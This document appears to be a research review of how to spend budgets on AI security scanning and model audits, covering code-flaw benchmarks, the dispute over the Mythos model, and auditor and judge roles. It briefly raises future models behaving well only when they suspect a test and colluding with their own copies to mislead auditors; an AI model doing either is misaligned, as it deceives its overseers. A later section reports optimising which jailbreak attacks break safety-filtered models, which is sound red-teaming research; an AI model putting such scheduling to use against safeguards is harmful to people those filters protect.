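In Snyk's study, paying more for a model sometimes led to more correctly identified flaws and sometimes to fewer. The study, *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (Tal, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested AI security tools on 108 flaws in 20 web applications. A report counted as correct only if it gave the right type of flaw and located its start and end to within two lines of code.

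In Claude Code's review command, Claude Opus 5 cost 4.2 times as much as Claude Sonnet 5 and matched 85 flaws, compared with Sonnet's 73. The extra 12 cost roughly $10 each. In OpenAI's Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol cost 35 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna but matched only 34 flaws, compared with Luna's 45.

The second result depends heavily on the scoring rule. Sol often identified the right flaw but reported a line slightly above the dangerous one. Tal and colleagues rescored the same reports with other tolerances.

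| Reported line may be off by | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 lines | 15 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 lines | 45 | 35 | 34 |
| 10 lines | 61 | 63 | 71 |

With a tolerance of ten lines, the order reverses and Sol leads Luna by ten flaws. Sol still cost about $745 to Luna's $21, so each extra match cost around $72. Which model found more therefore depends on a tolerance that the researchers chose. Tests of model behaviour have the same weakness, since a judge's cut-off for what counts as a failure can change how the auditors rank.

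Reasoning effort made a smaller difference. Opus 5 matched 81 flaws at medium effort and 85 at a very high setting, which cost about twice as much, or about $21 per extra flaw. Each setting had only one run, the runs were a month apart, and a gap of four could be chance.

Changing the instructions helped more than raising the effort. Claude Code's built-in review command instructs the model to leave out some types of flaw and to report others only when it is very sure. Using the same model and effort on 19 of the applications, Tal and colleagues replaced that command with a general audit prompt. Matches rose from 83 to 93 of 105, and the cost fell by 37 per cent.

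Adding a different kind of tool also helped. Snyk's conventional scanner, which uses no language model, matched 89 flaws in eight minutes. The scanner and Opus 5 together matched 101, while the best pair of AI configurations matched 89. Adding five more AI configurations to the scanner and Opus 5 did not raise the total. The exact margin should be treated with some caution because all the researchers work for Snyk, which sells the scanner, and the scanner helped to standardise the names for types of flaw.

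How much a larger budget helps also depends on the kind of task. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack exercises with defensive investigations, in which an agent searches security logs to work out what an intruder did. On the attack exercises, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1 per cent with a cap of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 per cent with a cap of $2.10. On the investigations, doubling the cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 per cent.

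Claude Opus 4.8 was the best investigator, with 93.9 per cent of the points and the lowest cost per point. It made 603 tool calls, against 4,450 for DeepSeek at the lower cap. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing searches carefully mattered more than the number of searches. The logs have been public for years and some models could answer questions without opening them, so every model's score may be too high. If the pattern holds, extra budget should help more in red-teaming, where each attempt gets a clear result, than in an open-ended audit, where the auditor has to interpret scattered evidence.

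On the attack exercises, too, a stronger model sometimes cost less. Under the same $2.10 cap, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1 per cent at $1.16 per solution, while DeepSeek solved 86.4 per cent at $1.45. DeepSeek cost more per solution because it made about seven times as many tool calls. Some newer models were unusable regardless of budget, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 of 117 attempts and Claude Fable 5 refused all of them.

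### The dispute over Mythos

The best-known argument about cheap and strong models began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could fix important systems before similar models spread.

The same day, Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this ability was already widely available. He gave eight small or cheap models code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. Only one model fully explained a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD, and another explained it partly. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in the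 system around the model, and that many adequate models looking everywhere would beat one brilliant model that has to guess where to look.

The main objection is that Fort had already isolated the faulty function, so the models did not have to search for it. Some of his prompts also hinted at the flaw. Fort acknowledged this and called the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an unguided search.

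A reader then raised a second problem. One of the models still reported a flaw after the developers had fixed the code. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired function. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only GPT-OSS-120B was right every time. If a model flags both the broken and the repaired version, its report gives the tester almost no information about whether the code is flawed.

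Semgrep, another company that sells code scanners, ran a simpler test, described in *Needles and haystacks*. It asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to find the vulnerability in the file that contained it, with eight tests per model. None found either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD flaw, and most still failed when Semgrep pointed them to the right function. This counts against Fort's claim, but three of the five were frontier models, so the test also shows that strong public models achieve little with a bare prompt. Vidoc Security's *we reproduced anthropics mythos findings with public models* reports better results with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a workflow that split the code into chunks, and concludes that public models already have the abilities Anthropic described.

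Ten runs of a model at a tenth of the price cost the same as one run of the expensive model, and they produce ten sets of reports to check. Semgrep still thinks cheap models can make sense, since the ten runs may find what the one expensive run finds, but this saves money only if the strong model would also have needed several runs.

A week later, Fort replied with *System Over Model*, which describes a search that did not isolate any code beforehand. A simple program sends every file of a codebase to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws and then reviews its own findings several times. Fort ran it with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano on the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, and hundreds of findings survived the review. He examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores more closely with AI coding assistants and reported several real bugs to the developers.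 A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one of them, and others were still under investigation.

The reply also answers the objection about repaired code. This time six models saw the whole file, with the review stage added. They wrongly flagged the repaired version in only 1 of 18 runs, but they caught the original flaw in 13 of 18, whereas the earlier models had caught it every time. The comparison is rough because the models were different. The review stage seems to have filtered out most of the false flags and some of the real finds.

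All of this work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model calls, not counting review time. If each of the 30 to 40 findings took an hour to review at $60 an hour, the review would have cost $1,800 to $2,400, or about 20 times as much as the model calls.

The scan supports the claim that cheap models can find real, unknown flaws in a large codebase if a program gives them every file and filters the results. This is a narrower claim than the one in Fort's first article. Fort does not report that the scan found the OpenBSD flaw, which was the harder of the two. He also expects this method would miss most of the flaws that AISLE's full system has found in the OpenSSL encryption library.

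His comparison of prices is weaker. He sets the small model's price against a quoted cost for Mythos in the tens of thousands of dollars, but Anthropic's published figure is for a whole search, in which about a thousand runs cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) puts the cost at no more than $417 to $833 per reported finding, if "several dozen" means 24 to 48. The single run that found the showcased OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. The cost per finding is again c/p, with runs at $20 or less and roughly one run in 20 to 40 producing a finding.

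Later evidence has not shown how much better Mythos is at finding flaws at equal cost. Companies that used it reported a sharp rise in the number of flaws they found, but they also had up to $100 million in free credits, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranks it 15th of 17 for finding one type of access-control flaw, behind an open model that cost $4.29 a run. However, Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and had it look for many other types of flaw at the same time.

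Epoch AI sees a clear lead for Mythos in turning a known flaw into a working attack. In finding flaws, it thinks the advantage is more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws matter. These would reduce the hours people spend checking, which a comparison of model prices leaves out.

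## How researchers advise spending the budget, and why they disagree

Most published advice on this choice comes from people who build testing tools, and their tools serve different purposes. Petri's users look for problems that nobody has described yet. Simpleaudit's users usually want to know which of several models is safer to deploy. Fort's company searches software for security flaws.

### What the tool builders recommend

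Meridian Labs tells Petri users that choosing the right model for each role matters more than any other setting. It warns that "a weak auditor is the most common cause of disappointing audits". It recommends the strongest available model as judge, because a weak judge's scores can be noisy enough to hide real differences between targets. It also recommends high reasoning effort for the judge, because "the extra tokens are spent once per audit, not once per turn".

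In practice, the strong auditor is often a mid-priced model. Meridian Labs' sample command uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning effort as the auditor and the more expensive Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort as the judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues also used Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, with two stronger models at high effort as judges.

Simula gives simpleaudit's users the opposite advice about the auditor: "don't reach for the strongest available model by default", because a very strong auditor makes every candidate look equally unsafe. Gautam and colleagues measured how much each role affects the score using partial eta-squared, the share of variation that one factor explains after allowing for the others. The values were 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. When they added GPT-5 to the auditors and judges, the auditor's value rose to 0.39 and the judge's fell to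 0.18.

They argue that the judge affects scores mostly through its harshness. A judge that marks every target down by the same amount leaves the difference between two targets unchanged, while a new auditor changes it. They did not measure how much of the judge's effect cancels out in this way. By default, they use the same model as auditor and judge, and they switch off the judge's reasoning because they see no demonstrated gain in reliability. The conflict over reasoning may arise because the judges do different tasks. The simpleaudit judge picks one of five severity levels, while Petri's fills in up to 38 scales.

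Fort prefers broad searches with cheap models. He says four things determine what a search finds: intelligence per token, tokens per dollar, tokens per second, and the security expertise built into the system. A frontier model is best only on intelligence per token.

Fort also found no model that was best at everything. In a test from May 2025, he showed more than 25 models a piece of code that looks unsafe but is harmless. The small GPT-OSS-20B judged it correctly. Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI models did not, though Anthropic's later Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 do. GPT-OSS-120B failed this test, although it did best on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD code. A model's rank on one task is therefore a weak guide to its rank on another, which is a good reason to run a pilot.

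Ahlqvist and colleagues say the choice between more turns and more realism depends on the target model. Current models don't seem to game tests often, which favours more turns, but this may change if future models deliberately behave well when they suspect a test. Their method for adding realism also relies on the target's honest opinion of what looks real, and a model that colluded with its own copies could deliberately give bad advice.

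### Advice for daily work

Safety researchers' guides to their daily work mostly concern speed. Perez (2024), in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, recommends trying an idea by hand before scaling it up. He advises sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in a chat window, then adding worked examples to the prompt, then trying best-of-N sampling, all before training anything. Perez, who works at Anthropic, wants frequent experiments to finish within about 16 hours, so that one night's results can shape the next day's work. If a run is too slow, he suggests a smaller model or a test set of 300 to 1,000 examples.

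Hughes and Perez (2025), in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, suggest testing one model on one data set before adding more. For overnight runs, they favour the providers' batch services, which are cheaper and handle more calls. A batch can take hours to return, so it suits independent attempts and judging but not a 30-turn audit, where each message depends on the last reply. A reader's comment under the article advises estimating the cost before a run and checking the estimate soon after the run starts. That check would have revealed the caching fault that doubled Ahlqvist and colleagues' bill.

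Hughes and Perez also want researchers to talk to the best models all the time, so they know what those models can do. Together, the two guides support starting with the best model while the volume is tiny and economising when it grows. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* extends the argument to research done by AI agents. A simple starting rule is to spend about as much on the agents' inference as on the experiments they run, which often means experimenting on models much smaller than frontier models.

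No one seems to have surveyed safety researchers about how they divide their inference spending. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers about computing in general. Heavy users of computing worried more about running short and more often made extra computing their top budget priority.

MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, offered its autumn 2026 fellows $8,000 a month for compute, on top of a $5,000 stipend. Anthropic offers its fellows about $15,000 a month for compute and $3,850 a week in pay. At Ahlqvist and colleagues' price of $0.93 for an ordinary audit of Sonnet 4.6, the monthly MATS compute allowance would buy about 8,600 audits, but a fellow reading full-time for a month could get through only about 1,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. The same money would buy just over 400 refined audits at $19.20 each, and one person could read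 all of those.

### Why the advice differs

Researchers disagree partly because testers don't always know what to look for. When they have a fixed list of behaviours and a clear sign of success, making many cheap attempts raises the chance of success. In an open-ended audit, the auditor has to recognise a problem that nobody has described, and AuditBench and the Windows study both showed that weak models often miss evidence in front of them.

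The value of finding a failure matters too. Let L be what one more confirmed failure is worth to the tester, with c, f and v as in the formula for checking costs. Under the Beta model from the section on repeated sampling, another attempt after i failures on a behaviour is worth making while

(L − v) × a/(a + b + i) > c + v × f

With that section's values (a = 0.4, b = 11.5, attempts at 5 cents), checks at $1 and a false-flag rate of 1 per cent, the tester should stop after about 48 attempts on a behaviour if a failure is worth $10, about 650 if it is worth $100, and about 6,600 if it is worth $1,000. An academic who needs a few examples and a developer about to release a model should therefore spend very different sums on the same test. The largest figure depends on the far tail of a fitted curve, where forecasts are least reliable.

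Testers also differ in who checks the findings. Fort measures success by whether software maintainers accept his company's reports, so the company has to filter its findings before sending them. A benchmark study can leave all the checking to a judge model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats generating candidates and evaluating them as separate budgets. Picking the highest-scoring candidate can give worse results as the number of candidates grows, because the winner is more likely to be one that benefits from the checker's mistakes. Evaluation can also outgrow generation, since comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 comparisons.

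Some teams run out of time or capacity before they run out of money. According to Meridian Labs, providers' rate limits usually determine how many audits can run at once, and exceeding them triggers retries that slow everything down. A team at its limit on one model can work faster by moving some audits to another, even if the second model is no cheaper per failure found.

A tester who has to compare targets should spend money on repeats. In a purchasing example, Gautam and colleagues compared two families of open models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis scored 6 to 14 points higher at three of the four sizes. When two of the Borealis models were rerun, their scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If Gemma's scores vary by about 5 points too, comparing a single run of each model would rank the wrong one higher about one time in five when the true gap is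 6 points. With ten runs each, that would happen less than once in 200 comparisons. Simula estimates that a run of 24 scenarios on OpenAI models costs $3 to $6, so ten runs on each of two candidates would cost $60 to $120.

For comparisons, Meridian Labs similarly recommends keeping the scoring scales fixed and looking at differences between runs, since absolute scores are less reliable. It also tells users to check first for audits that failed or got stuck in loops, because their scores reflect the auditor's failure, not the target's behavior. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that red-teamers fix their attempt budgets in advance and report the attacker, the judge and the stopping rule, since success rates after one attempt and after many measure different things.

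### Splitting the budget by role

When Gautam and colleagues used the same 122-billion-parameter model as auditor and judge, the target used about 48 per cent of the tokens, the auditor 34 per cent and the judge 18 per cent. The research question determines which model is the target, so even if the auditor and judge used no tokens, the total would only fall by about half. If a role accounts for a share s of the bill and its new model costs k times as much as the old one, the bill is multiplied by 1 + s(k − 1). If all three roles start at the same token price, a judge that costs five times as much would raise the bill by 72 per cent, and an equally expensive auditor would raise it by 136 per cent.

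In the earlier example of 100 scenarios on ten targets, the suite costs $436 with a strong writer, auditor and judge. Switching only the auditor to a cheap model cuts the cost to $138, while switching only the judge cuts it to $345, a saving of $91. But if the cheap judge wrongly flags ten more of the 1,000 transcripts, and each takes ten minutes to check at $60 an hour, the extra checking costs $100. So the judge is usually the first role to upgrade. Upgrading the auditor next makes sense if a pilot shows that a stronger one finds failures the cheap one misses.

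### Adjusting the plan as results come in

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a study from October, tests whether it pays to change the plan during a test. The researchers took a fixed library of 30 known attacks and allowed five attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, stopping at the first success. They compared four ways of choosing which attacks to try first:

- **Past record:** the attacks with the highest success rates on 50 other requests go first.
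- **Model's ranking:** GPT-4o ranks the attacks for each request, using the past record and a short description of each attack.
- **Thompson sampling:** the program keeps a Beta distribution for each attack's success rate. Before each request it draws a random value from every distribution and tries the attacks in order of those values. Afterwards it updates the distributions with the results.
- **Model's ranking with feedback:** GPT-4o's ranking shifts according to what worked on earlier requests.

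In Thompson sampling, each attack's past record had the weight of only five attempts. An attack with a 60 per cent record starts with an expected success rate of 57 per cent, which drops to 33 per cent after five failures. Attacks with few results still get tried because the method draws a success rate for each attack at random, and the draw is sometimes high.

The table shows results against GPT-5.2, with and without a separate model that screens for harmful content. Each token figure is the total number of tokens the method used, divided by the number of requests on which it succeeded. The total includes the tokens GPT-4o read, with each cached token counted as a tenth of a token.

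| Method | Broken, no filter | Tokens per broken request | Broken, with filter | Tokens per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past record | 77% | 4,600 | 19% | 70,100 |
| Model's ranking | 79% | 7,100 | 28% | 80,400 |
| Thompson sampling | 78% | 3,100 | 25% | 45,500 |
| Model's ranking with feedback | 80% | 5,900 | 35% | 37,600 |

Without the filter, the past record was a good guide, and all four methods broke about the same share of requests. Thompson sampling used the fewest tokens. With the filter, the record was out of date. The attack that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and the one ranked seventh became the best. Feedback helped most here, though the price of the text GPT-4o reads affects the comparison. If cached text costs half the normal price, the last figure rises to about 50,000 and Thompson sampling becomes the cheapest method per broken request in both conditions.

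Learning can lower the success rate when the past record is already right. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the easiest target, following the past record succeeded on the first attempt for 92 per cent of requests, compared with 86 per cent for Thompson sampling.

Building the record by trying 30 attacks on 50 requests takes 1,500 attempts, three times as many as the test that followed could use. Without any record, a random order broke 19 per cent of requests on GPT-5.2 and Thompson sampling broke 64 per cent, compared with 78 per cent when it had the record. A team with old results should use them, but a team without them can get most of the benefit from feedback alone.

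Adaptive methods are less suitable for comparing targets, because each target faces a different mix of attacks. The order of the requests also changed the five-attempt success rate, by 2 to 8 points for Thompson sampling and by at most 2 points for GPT-4o's ranking with feedback. The study did not test choosing between a cheap and a strong attacker, but the same kind of feedback could guide that choice.

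### Running a pilot

A tester can settle much of the question with a small trial:

1. Decide what counts as a failure, what finding one is worth, and whether the results have to be comparable across targets. Fix the judge.
2. Draw a random sample of behaviours and run every option on it, using about a tenth of the budget. Include some models or scenarios known to be harmless.
3. Check every flag by hand, and some unflagged outputs, to estimate p and f for each option. Count refusals separately.
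4. Work out the cost per confirmed failure, [c + v(p + f)]/p, and note which behaviours only one option broke.
5. Fit the sampling curve for the leading option. This takes about 64 attempts per behaviour, going by Singh and Singh's data.
6. Spend the main part of the budget on the leader, and leave a behaviour when the leader's next success there would cost more than the runner-up's.
7. Keep the rest for behaviours that no cheap run has broken, and use a stronger model or a different kind of attempt on them.

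An open-ended audit has no list of behaviours to sample, so its pilot needs models with planted faults, like those in AuditBench.

A pilot with few successes can reliably show only large differences in cost. If two options succeed s₁ and s₂ times, chance alone can make their estimated costs differ by a factor of about exp(1.96 × √(1/s₁ + 1/s₂)). That factor is 2.4 with ten successes each, 1.7 with 30 and 1.3 with 100. The real uncertainty is larger when the successes cluster on a few behaviours. If the pilot can't separate the options, it is reasonable to choose the more convenient one. Microsoft (2026) tells software developers that paying $0.02 more per task to use one model for everything can be the better deal.

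The two invented models from the section on repeated sampling can serve as an example. The cheap one (5 cents an attempt, 2 per cent success rate) can break only half the behaviours, while the strong one (1 dollar an attempt, 10 per cent success rate) can break them all. The tester knows none of these success rates and has $1,500 to test 300 behaviours, and checks are free. The tester runs a pilot on 20 behaviours, making 50 attempts with the cheap model and 5 with the strong one on each, which costs $150.

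On average each model succeeds ten times, so finding a failure seems to cost $5 with the cheap model and $10 with the strong one. A twofold gap could be due to chance. The pilot also can't show that the cheap model is unable to break half the behaviours. It breaks about 6 of the 20, which is close to the 8 or so it would break if its success rate were 1 per cent on every behaviour. The last step therefore keeps some money back even when the cheap model looks clearly better.

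The tester then gives the cheap model up to 50 attempts at each remaining behaviour and spends what is left on the strong model.

| Plan for $1,500 | Behaviours broken, of 300 |
|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 143 |
| Strong model only | 150 |
| Pilot, then cheap model, then strong model | 179 |
| Cheap model, then strong model, without a pilot | 184 |

Fifty attempts is close to the best point to switch to the strong model. After 54 failures in a row, the chance that the cheap model can break a behaviour at all has fallen from a half to a quarter, and its next success would cost about $10, the same as a success with the strong model.

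The tester lost about five behaviours by running the pilot, and would have lost more with a larger one. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), a study of checking computer-aided design programs, found a similar trade-off. Under a fixed budget, checking each program more thoroughly could make the whole evaluation less reliable, because it left money for fewer tasks and fewer independent attempts. Plans that tuned spending to measured costs and variation did not consistently beat a good fixed level of checking.

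The gain from mixing models also depends on the budget per behaviour. With 500 behaviours and the same $1,500, the pilot and mixture would break about 201 of them, and the cheap model alone about 200.
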